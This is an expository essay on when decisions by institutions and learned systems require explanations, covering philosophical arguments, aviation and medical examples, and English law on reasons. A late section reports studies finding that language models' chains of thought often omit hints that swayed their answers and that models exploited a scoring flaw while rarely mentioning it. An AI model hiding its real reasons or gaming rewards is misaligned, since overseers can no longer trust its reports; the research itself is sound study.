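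However, surprise can raise the benefit of an explanation less than significance can. A probability cannot exceed 1, so surprise can raise the benefit of explaining an ordinary refusal by a factor of twenty at most, while the stakes have no upper limit. Even if the subscriber were certain to dislike the film, explaining the recommendation would be worth only 5 cents.

Neither feature exactly matches its term. Someone may lose her home because of a decision, but the value of correction is zero if nobody can reverse the decision, compensate her or learn anything for the next case. Surprise likewise counts only when it is evidence of error, and a lottery winner's surprise is not evidence that the draw went wrong.

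The middle term depends heavily on the kind of explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines explanations that name a change that would have reversed the decision, such as €5,000 more income for a refused loan applicant. Software can generate these counterfactual explanations easily, without anyone understanding the model's internal workings, but Huang and Grote find them an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation.

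Suppose an applicant earns €50,000, but a clerk types €30,000, and the bank's cut-off is €35,000. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more income, the statement is true of the file, but she will conclude that she needs to earn €55,000, and the typing error will stay hidden. Huang and Grote suggest letting decision subjects, the people about whom a decision is made, test a limited number of changes of their own. If this applicant entered her real income and the system approved the loan, she would know that something was wrong with her file. An explanation that takes very little effort to give can therefore still be a poor choice, because it may reduce the chance of finding a mistake even more than it reduces the effort.

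### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up costs and benefits without regard to who bears them. In the loan example, the bank pays €20 and the applicant gains €50, so a bank that considered only its own costs and benefits would not explain its decision. Measuring the value of correction in money also favours people who borrow large sums, though €200 may matter more to a poor applicant than €2,000 to a rich one. Finally, the bank will usually estimate its own error rate, although it may not know the rate and has an incentive to underestimate it.

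A duty to explain can affect a decision before anyone asks for an explanation. Directors who know they will have to account for a deal in public may decide against it. This deterrent effect is probably the main reason to require an explanation from them, and the formula leaves it out.

An explanation may also matter apart from anything it achieves. Drawing on the philosopher Seth Lazar, Robinson (2022) suggests in *AI and the Value of Explanations* that a worker who won't tell a colleague why she borrowed his mug may be refusing to treat him as a moral equal. Almost nothing needs correcting in this case, yet many people would think she owes him an answer. Robinson doubts that organisations can give explanations of this kind, since they lack the mental states needed to recognise someone as an equal. If so, this reason for explaining applies more to colleagues than to banks.

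The formula's most serious omission concerns correct decisions. It would give a bank that never made a mistake no reason to explain its refusals, because P(error) would be zero. But an applicant it rightly refused would still want to know how to get a loan next year.

### Informed self-advocacy

This is one of the interests on which Kate Vredenburgh bases her case for a right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She opens with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and, a year later, executed without ever learning the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can neither avoid punishment by obeying them nor appeal. Vredenburgh finds a milder version in Washington, D.C., which introduced a model for rating teachers in 2009 and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and its details were proprietary, so teachers could find nobody to tell them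 why they had lost their jobs.

Josef K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, a group of abilities that people need in dealing with institutions. These are the abilities to represent their interests to those who make the rules, to plan their conduct around the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness, which is the only one of the three that is about catching errors.

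Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh regards a right as a limit on a decision-maker's discretion. To justify a right, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes. She confines the right to an explanation to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because the institutions either exercise coercive power or distribute goods that everyone needs. A film service would hardly qualify, but much of the credit market might. The argument applies to human bureaucracies as well as to software.

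A right to an explanation would work differently from the formula even if the formula added the value of planning to the value of correction. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, Vredenburgh said that calling something a right implies that only very high costs could justify withholding it. Suppose an explanation costs a bank €20 and brings an applicant €15 of benefit in total. Under the formula, the bank should not explain, but a right would require it to do so as long as banks can reasonably bear the €20 cost.

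It might be enough to give people evidence of unfairness, which is often easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, all of which involved personality tests, and was rejected each time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, so his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Behm never got an explanation, but the complaint could be filed without one. Vredenburgh asks us to imagine other Kyles whose fathers are not lawyers. They would probably not have known that a red score was grounds for complaint, because they would not have known what the test was supposed to show or why an employer thought it relevant.

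This explains why she wants institutions to state the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for having that rule. To help people plan, she also wants them to be told what generally leads to the result the rules reward, such as which habits make people more likely to repay a loan. She does not ask for a detailed history of each decision, which would be expensive to produce and hard to understand. Institutions could describe their rules in fairly general terms, and experts could offer people free help in using them.

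An Australian welfare scheme, later known as Robodebt, shows how much a general description can reveal. The system averaged a person's yearly income over every fortnight of the year and compared the result with the benefits she had received. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly claimed benefits. Anyone with seasonal work can see the flaw in that rule without inspecting individual files. But a general description is much less useful for finding a typing error, and in such cases Vredenburgh's right may give an applicant less than she needs.

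### Legitimate authority

Vredenburgh's right to an explanation belongs to the person affected, whereas Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern owe explanations primarily to the political community as a whole. He separates three questions about power, which are whether someone uses it for good ends, whether she uses it in the right way, and whether she has the right to use it at all. A wise decision settles only the first. When the stakes are high, a reasonably competent citizen must also be able to tell that the people who govern her follow proper procedures and have the authority to govern.

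Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer selects them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. If the constable had authority, his order would give you some reason to obey, but neither you nor anyone else can check whether he has it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority. If he is right, even a sensible order from a constable would not bind you, and openness is part of having authority, as well as a way to detect its abuse.

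This duty is in some ways weaker than one might expect. Those in power need not explain every decision, as long as they can when the community asks. They can often explain the whole system instead of single cases, and sometimes do so in confidence to elected representatives, as an army might explain its use of AI. Explaining in confidence also answers the worry that people will exploit the rules once they know them. Lazar does not require a technical account of how a learned system works inside. Citizens need to know which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who authorised its use.

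Lazar's account also changes what counts as significant. Promoting or burying one person's post on a social network may matter very little, but making the same choice across millions of posts can shape public debate. Someone applying a formula to one decision at a time would conclude that none needed explaining, while Lazar thinks the company owes the public an explanation of the system.

Some critics reply that accuracy matters more. Given a choice between a treatment that doctors understand and one that works better for unknown reasons, they argue, a patient would take the one that works better. Lazar answers that medicine is a special case, because trials can verify that a treatment works and because patients usually have reason to trust doctors, whose interests match their own. But when a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will be rearrested, nobody can find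 out what he would have done if released. Lazar's answer seems good where nobody can independently check accuracy. It is weaker for loans, at least those that a bank grants, because the bank later learns who repaid.

It is also less clear that a bank governs anybody. Lazar uses "governing" to mean setting, applying and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. That description fits a welfare office and perhaps a dominant social network, but it only loosely fits one lender among many. Vredenburgh's argument probably offers more to the applicant in an ordinary loan refusal.

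*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes Lazar's idea further by treating opacity as a defect of legitimacy, on the ground that people cannot accept an authority as rightful without access to its reasons or to "credible substitutes for them". Allowing substitutes weakens the requirement considerably, because an audit or an independent appeal might qualify.

### The case against a general right

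Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider three versions of the right: one to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, one based on the idea that public power must rest on reasons citizens can share, and one to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They think each is unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to secure what its supporters want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

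Their claim that worthwhile explanations are rare shows why an explanation should be compared with the checks already in place rather than with doing nothing. Suppose the bank already runs an audit that catches nine in ten of the mistakes an explanation would reveal. The additional benefit of explaining an ordinary refusal of the large loan then falls from €50 to €5, well below the cost of €20. For the surprising refusal it falls from €400 to €40, which still exceeds the cost. On these figures, explanations remain worthwhile in a few suspicious cases, much as Karlan and Kugelberg suggest. A bank without a good audit could not justify withholding an explanation of the ordinary refusal this way, because the benefit would still be €50.

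The point about rarity has less force against the rest of Vredenburgh's argument. An audit can correct an applicant's file, but it doesn't show her how to qualify next year or help her object to the rule. Published lending criteria might do both, and Karlan and Kugelberg could argue that publishing them is a better means than a right to an explanation. But publishing the criteria with the reasons for them would be very close to what Vredenburgh asks for, so the dispute is partly about what to call an explanation.

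Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy. Governments routinely rely on models of epidemics or the climate that few citizens could understand. Vredenburgh can reply that her argument covers every unavoidable hierarchy, automated or not. Lazar denies that he holds machines to a higher standard than people. He asks institutions that use software to state their procedures and evidence, as human officials can do without revealing their private motives.

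Cordasco and colleagues raise another objection. They accept that self-advocacy matters but deny that it can support a general right to an explanation by itself. Explanations are useful for self-advocacy only if they track the truth and can be independently checked, but in some decisions the decision-maker has to discover the relevant criteria while deciding. An editor choosing between first novels could give fully checkable reasons if she judged by length and spelling, but she would choose worse books. Cordasco and colleagues argue that the same conflict between checkable reasons and accurate decisions arises in AI systems, and that where people are still owed a detailed explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust. The objection seems strongest for hiring and editing, and fairly weak for loans or welfare payments, where an institution can usually state its criteria beforehand.

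Recent replies to the sceptics tend to change what has to be explained. Huang and Grote think easily produced counterfactual explanations ease the worry that a right would demand too much of institutions, though their own findings about hidden errors limit how far this helps. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, addresses critics who think a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. He points out that people often make the final decision using a system's output, so an accurate system does not guarantee good results. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, largely because they kept their own answers when the system disagreed.

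This shows that accuracy is not enough, but it does not show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman grants that the explanations now available for AI systems typically fall short. He therefore asks that people be able to explain the final decision, even if they cannot explain the system that supported them. A loan officer might use an opaque program to pick out files for a second look, then decide each one based on income and debt, and give the applicant those reasons. This would answer the objection that explanations are impossible to obtain, but it works only if she really decides for those reasons, rather than following the program and rationalising the decision afterwards.

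## How the criteria apply to learned systems

Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a learned system but keeps the same loans, rules and applicants. To tell whether the applicants now have more or less reason to ask for explanations, we have to separate the criteria about the decision from those about the decision-maker.

### External and internal factors

Doshi-Velez and colleagues call a factor extrinsic when it belongs to the setting of a decision, such as the decision's significance, the social norms that govern it, and how far an explanation would inform future action. They expect these factors to stay much the same whoever decides. For example, a family denied a mortgage loses the chance to buy a house whether a person or a program made the decision.

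One factor intrinsic to the decision-maker is what it records. People usually remember something of why they acted, so others can wait for a dispute before asking. A doctor who is sued over a diagnosis can still give her reasons, even if she wrote none down. A learned system keeps only what its designers set it up to keep, and they may have had good reasons, such as privacy, for deleting the rest. A bank that uses such a system to assess applications must therefore decide before the first one arrives whether it will be able to explain a refusal later.

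An organisation that uses a learned system also has to choose in advance which terms its explanations will use. If a lawyer unexpectedly asks a doctor whether a patient's age affected her judgement, she can at least try to answer. But if a system's data never included age, nobody can find out which of its inputs stand in for age. A bank that wants to show that its system does not discriminate against older people may have to collect their ages.

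Software also has advantages over human decision-makers. It can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, and an examiner can rerun a case with one detail changed. A loan officer cannot repeat a case this way because she cannot forget her first decision. She may also want to please her manager, whereas Doshi-Velez and colleagues regard AI systems as free of social pressure.

| Internal factor | Loan officer | Learned scoring system | Chatbot |
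|---|---|---|---|
| Record of reasons | Memory, perhaps notes | Whatever the designers chose to store | A transcript, if someone keeps it |
| Repeating the decision | Never under quite the same conditions | Exact, if the bank keeps the inputs and the version | Possible, but answers may vary between runs |
| Self-report | Often inaccurate | None | Fluent, but often inaccurate |
| Social pressure | Considerable | None | Tends to agree with the user |

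The original 2017 comparison had no column for chatbots, which fit it poorly. A chatbot may change its answer because the user has hinted at the one they want, which looks much like giving in to social pressure.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that, for now, an AI system should be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to do so. Otherwise a bank could escape its duties by letting software make its decisions. They would not yet require more than that, because explanations take engineering work and can limit a system's performance.

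### Factors that depend on both

Surprise is neither purely external nor purely internal, because a new decision-maker can change both the decisions and what people expect of them.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two properties of learned systems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them. It is nonintuitive when people can understand the rule but not why it should hold. They borrow legal scholar Paul Ohm's hypothetical example of marketers who choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Similarly, an applicant who learned that the bank had refused her because of the fruit she buys would understand the rule but be more puzzled than before.

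Inscrutability and nonintuitiveness call for different explanations. A simple summary may be enough for an inscrutable model whose decisions look sensible. When a model is nonintuitive, people want to know why the rule is what it is, and Selbst and Barocas suggest that developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected. They add that insisting on causes instead of correlations would not remove the problem, because the true causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

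Surprise is also weaker evidence of error when a system has found real patterns that people would not expect. In the earlier loan example, a bank that handled files properly refused people with excellent records only 4 per cent of the time, and a surprising refusal raised the probability of a mistake from 5 to about 40 per cent. Suppose a learned system, working as it should, refuses such people 12 per cent of the time. The probability of a mistake after the same refusal is then

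(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.12) ≈ 0.18

The applicant is just as surprised, but her surprise is weaker evidence that the decision is wrong. The calculation is valid only if the unexpected patterns are genuine. One image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, so she has reason to want evidence that the patterns are genuine before she discounts her surprise.

Even significance differs between a person and a learned system when one looks beyond a single decision. A loan officer with a prejudice against one street can harm only the people who apply to her. If thirty banks use a program with the same flaw, people on that street may be unable to borrow anywhere. An explanation that uncovers the flaw is also more useful in the program's case, because the developer can correct every copy at once.

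### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanation to a different feature, incompleteness in the formalisation of a problem. Developers train and test a learned system against a target they can write down, such as predicting who will repay. If the target leaves out part of what people want, the system can score well on every test and still do the wrong thing.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of estimating the position of a missile from several measurements. Suppose one radar has a typical error of 30 metres and another has an independent error of 40 metres. The best combination of the two has a typical error of

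1 / √(1/30² + 1/40²) = 24 metres

An operator can reason with that number, and a third radar would make it smaller. But the number does not cover the possibility that someone entered the wrong location for one of the radars, or that the object is an airliner. More measurements of the same kind would not help with either.

Statisticians can calculate how uncertain a small data set makes a lender's predictions, but the lender has no comparable figure for how far its idea of a good borrower departs from a fair one.

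Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which such gaps arise, including science, safety and ethics. In science, nobody can fully specify in advance what would count as the knowledge being sought. In safety, engineers cannot list every situation in which a semi-autonomous car might fail. In ethics, fairness may be too abstract to write into a program, and developers may not have thought of every bias. For example, nobody set out to build gender bias into the numerical representations of words that language software uses, and researchers noticed it only afterwards.

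Sometimes the system optimizes a substitute for the real goal. For example, a medical program might recommend the drug that lowers cholesterol most without accounting for whether patients will keep taking it. In the remaining case, developers can define two goals precisely, such as privacy and accurate prediction, but do not fully know how the two trade off, so someone may have to weigh them case by case.

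An explanation can expose these gaps because a person reading it may notice what the target left out. A doctor who sees that the program considered only cholesterol will probably ask about side effects. This works only if the reader knows enough to notice that a factor is absent. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation just one of the ways to make gaps visible.

Incompleteness also depends partly on the decision-maker. The bank's written instructions to its officers are incomplete too, but an officer who learns that an applicant's income fell because she was on maternity leave may realise the rule was not meant for such a case. A system trained only to predict repayment will not flag the case unless its developers thought to check for it.

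### Postal codes and aircraft

Doshi-Velez and Kim write that a system needs no explanation if unacceptable results would have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well, and tested the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are advertising servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

The postal code sorter fits both exceptions fairly well. A misread digit usually delays a letter by a few days. Reading the digits correctly is nearly the whole task, so the error rate measures almost everything that matters. If a machine misreads one code in a thousand, the post office can learn this by checking a sample of envelopes, then decide whether to buy a better machine.

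Collision avoidance can fit only the second exception, since an error may kill hundreds of people. The standard system on airliners tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they normally carry out the manoeuvre themselves, so the claim that it works without human intervention is also not quite right. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while their collision avoidance system was telling them to climb. That crew had no time to study an explanation and needed a clear rule, learned beforehand, about which instruction to follow.

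*Trustworthy Machine Learning* objects that all three examples leave out the recipient of the explanation. Like the postal engineer who has to debug a sorter, an aviation company needs to understand its collision avoidance system to stay in control of whatever may happen. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) says that in aviation, the designer, the authorities, the pilot and the accident investigator might each need a different explanation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly distinguishes ordinary users, who want an explanation that is easy to understand and has few details, from developers, who need a precise and complete one to validate a model.

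This objection is correct, but it does not show that anyone owes letter writers an explanation of the sorter. The engineer needs an explanation because her job is to keep the machine working. If one person's practical need were enough to show that a system "needs explaining", nearly every system would need explaining, and the term would no longer distinguish loan decisions from letter sorting.

The second exception also depends on the system as well as the problem. Engineers can trace each line of conventional aircraft software back to a written requirement, so they have an explanation before the aircraft flies. A neural network that replaced this software would take over a well-studied problem without the same traceability or record of safe use. The setting matters too. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) states that trained people will have to supervise autonomous ships for some time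 because collision avoidance at sea is so complicated, partly due to the international rules of navigation. It therefore proposes showing the supervisor alternative routes on the chart, with the reasons for preferring one to another.

### Statistical evidence and formal guarantees

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with statistical evidence and proof as ways of holding a system to account. People trust the postal sorter because of statistics, and encryption because mathematicians have proved some of its properties. They trust a lottery because it follows a fair procedure, although nobody can say why a particular number came up.

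A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. For instance, developers can build a lending model in which a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, all else being equal, and prove that this holds for all possible applicants. But the proof will not show that a clerk mistyped an income, or that the model should have considered savings.

Statistical evidence concerns how a system performs in practice, including the effects of things that nobody thought to model. It requires an agreed measure of success, and often people must wait for some bad outcomes before they can count them. That is a serious limitation when failures are rare and terrible. Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing, and let p be the chance of failure in any hour. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95 per cent level, satisfies

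(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show by experience alone that a system meets this target, its makers would need three billion flight hours without such a failure. Ten thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many hours.

| Ground for reliance | A question it can answer about lending | A question it leaves open |
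|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantee | Can a higher income ever lower a score? | Is the income on file correct? |
| Statistical evidence | How many borrowers repaid, and do refusal rates differ between groups? | Why did the bank refuse this applicant? |
| Explanation | What counted against this applicant? | How often does the system make mistakes? |

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend explanation for incompletely specified problems, where the objectives are unclear and the inputs may be wrong. Lending is partly such a problem, so a bank may need to explain its decisions. It can have excellent repayment figures and still refuse someone because of another person's debts.

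### Accuracy in medicine

*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) quotes at length the philosopher Alex London's argument that medicine often does without explanations and is right to do so. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism remains uncertain. Confident theories have also led doctors to give treatments that later turned out to harm patients. London concludes that people should judge a learned system, like a drug, by how well it works.

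Buijsman replies that London's examples concern treatments, whereas a diagnostic system makes or supports decisions. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, by pointing to the patient's symptoms and trials with similar patients. Buijsman adds that doctors who trusted bad theories were deciding for bad reasons, which suggests that reasons are worth examining.

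This reply does not settle the matter, because a doctor could explain her use of a diagnostic program in the same way, by saying that it was right for 95 per cent of similar patients in a trial. The stronger objection is that the evidence for learned systems is often weaker. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then measure how both groups fare. Developers often test a learned system only on old records, which may reflect decisions that doctors made at the time.

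*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes several models trained to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma had died less often in the records because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home because of the prediction would have deprived them of the care that had lowered their risk. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned.

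A proper trial would also have exposed the problem, though perhaps only after patients had died. London's argument is therefore much stronger for a system that has passed a trial under the conditions where doctors will use it than for one that has only predicted outcomes in past cases.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, whom Buijsman also discusses, defend reliability on more general grounds. They argue that explaining an opaque system with another piece of software merely moves the problem, since someone must then explain the second piece of software, and so on without end. But nobody has to understand how a tool works in order to check what it produces. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest treating the explanation as a simple rule that makes predictions of its own. If f(x) is the system's output for case x, and e is the rule offered as the explanation, the rule is faithful near x when

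e(x′) = f(x′) for cases x′ that differ only slightly from x

An auditor could make 200 small changes to a loan application and count how often the explanation correctly predicts the software's decision. If it does so 190 times, the explanation is correct for 95 per cent of the nearby cases tested, regardless of how the software produced it.

### Does the requirement attach to the decision?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that a decision requires an explanation because of its potential harm, regardless of who or what makes it. He therefore thinks that calls for "explainable AI" wrongly apply the requirement to the system instead of the decision. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself, but if she suddenly starts dancing, he accepts "I don't know" as an answer. Expecting an explanation for the hitting does not mean that children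 in general must be explainable.

A general requirement would therefore rule out useful systems for no good reason. A program that flags a suspicious card payment can let the customer confirm the purchase. Another program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it recognises 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and does so 30 seconds sooner on average. He thinks people should judge both programs by their accuracy.

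Robbins's account of the low-risk cases is too optimistic. He says the emergency program cannot cause harm, because missing a cardiac arrest leaves the caller no worse off than before. Yet he concedes in a note that operators might come to assume that all is well whenever the program gives no alert. He also says that if software labels a mole malignant, the consequence is simply a biopsy. But if it wrongly labels one harmless, the patient may not get a biopsy that she needs. Robbins notes that such software performs worse on dark skin. He is right that an explanation of one diagnosis would not reveal this, but separate accuracy figures for each group would.

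The view that only the decision matters also conflicts with the earlier example of the doctors, where only the new doctor has to explain her decisions to a colleague. Potential harm may determine which decisions might need an explanation, but the decision-maker's record helps determine which of them do.

In his other argument, the "catch", Robbins says that an explanation helps someone control a decision only if she can tell acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, he argues, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He concludes that learned systems should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

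Buijsman answers that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write down a complete rule. Most people can tell whether someone has identified a cat on sensible grounds, or whether a driver braked for a good reason, but nobody has defined a cat or good driving precisely enough for a programmer, which is why developers turned to machine learning. This answer seems right. A loan officer may know that income is relevant and height is not without knowing how much weight to give each of forty financial details. The objection is stronger for simple decisions, such as whether someone is old enough for a pension, where a written rule could replace the learned system.

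### The dispute over a double standard

Even when people and machines must both explain the same kind of decision, their explanations might have to meet different standards. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge's brain is also largely a black box, and her written reasons may omit influences she does not know about.

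Zerilli and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to explain behaviour. One can describe a chess computer by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as a player who wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett calls the third way the intentional stance, and people use it to explain one another. For example, they might say that Mary stayed at home because she wants to buy a house and believes she spent too much last week, without describing her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think explanations of automated decisions should normally be of this practical kind. They object to a British parliamentary committee's view that AI which could substantially affect someone's life should not be used unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation. Such a rule could exclude software from work in which human officials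 have never met that standard.

Zerilli's later paper *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* adds that an explanation of this kind must match what the system does. Saying that a lending program "believes" an applicant is a poor risk because of her debts is not enough if the program would have refused her even without them.

The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard that demands more explanation of software's decisions than of people's. Their main example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's stabilising software relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. It is true in a way that the software "believed" the nose was too high, but an engineer deciding what to change needs to know that the design depended on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue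 for the stricter standard because investigators can usually examine the design of software much better than that of a brain, and because people are responsible for what they design.

The example shows that engineers sometimes need to look inside a machine, but people wrote that software by hand, so it provides little evidence about learned systems. A second argument does concern learned systems. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's. If no ordinary concept corresponds to that quantity, there may be no true account of what the network "believes", and the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend will be unavailable.

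Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people and machines may be equally opaque but argues that this does not make them equally acceptable. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so their hidden processes go wrong in familiar ways, while learned systems change quickly and come from very different data and goals. A prejudiced official will probably be prejudiced in ways that an auditor has seen before, but a program's discrimination may take a new form and be hidden in a new way. This is a good reason to examine machines more closely, though not necessarily to require explanations, since an auditor might find an unfamiliar bias sooner by testing thousands of cases.

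Public opinion is a poor guide to who is right. Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers attribute the concern about algorithms to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others decide. If so, people may be demanding too little transparency from officials and too much from software.

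Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate when an explanation is due from what it should contain. The significance of a refused loan is no reason to require explanations for a program's refusals but not for a loan officer's. But if a bank can cheaply store every input and rerun the case, there is little reason to accept as vague an account of the program's decision as we would have to accept from a person. This modest double standard follows from the internal factors.

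### What people and language models say about their reasons

The case against a double standard depends partly on how badly people report their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and say why. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often do not observe the causes of their choices but infer them from general ideas about why people choose things.

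Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later argued that people are more reliable when they say aloud what they are thinking during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. Many language models now do something similar by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought disclose what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's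 39 per cent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a scoring flaw gave points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Without planted hints, the problem may be much rarer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place lies south of another and then the reverse. Some models consistently answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate of such rationalising was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. This is compatible with the figure of 25 per cent for the same model, because Chen's team measured how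 often the model mentioned an influence known to be present, whereas Arcuschin's measured how often one kind of hidden influence appeared in answers to ordinary questions.

A chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the task is too difficult for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR found in 2025 that models almost always revealed their use of a hint when the hint was so complicated that they had to work through it in writing.

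Explanations that learned systems give afterwards have the weakness that Nisbett and Wilson found in people's explanations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model produced a description of the school method, adding the digits and carrying the one. Its explanation presumably came from human texts about addition rather than from the way it had learned to add.

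More encouraging results come from *Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues. They trained models to make choices, such as which flat or loan to take, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. The training never stated these weights in words, but the models could report them with some accuracy. Training the models to report the weights made their reports more accurate, even for other choices. Developers may therefore be able to improve self-reports through training, but only where someone knows the right answers.

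All these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may not hold for newer ones. The rates also matter less than whether an examiner can check what influenced a particular decision. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it had influenced, because nobody can make the same choice twice without remembering the first. Chen and colleagues could ask the same model the same question with and without the hint, and compare the answers to see whether the hint had influenced that model.

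A bank whose chatbot explains refusals should test what influenced a decision rather than rely on the chatbot's account of it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an applicant's postcode influenced a refusal, and that the chatbot would mention this one time in four if it were true and never if it were false. If the chatbot does not mention the postcode, the probability falls only to about 16 per cent. Suppose instead that the bank reruns the application with other postcodes, a test that would detect the influence nine times in ten and never give a false positive. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. The bank could then use the chatbot to put the test result into plain words.

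## When the law requires reasons for human decisions

Courts and legislatures have had to decide which officials must give reasons, so their rules show how institutions have answered the question in practice. Judges usually publish the arguments that persuaded them, and because each rule burdens someone, the people who make it have a reason to be careful.

The record is still a biased sample. Courts rule only on disputes that people bring to them, and few people can afford to sue over a small grievance. A judge may also refuse to create a duty because she thinks Parliament should do it, a reason unrelated to whether the decision needs explaining. Agreement between English and American law is weaker evidence than it looks, because American law grew out of English law.

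### Life prisoners

In English law, public authorities have no general duty to give reasons, but fairness sometimes requires them even where no statute does. The leading case is *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Stephen Doody and three other men were serving life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary, a government minister, had set the number of years each had to serve as punishment before anyone would consider whether it was safe to release him. The men could work out their terms roughly (15 years, no more than 20, 12 and 11), but the minister would not tell them why he had chosen those terms.

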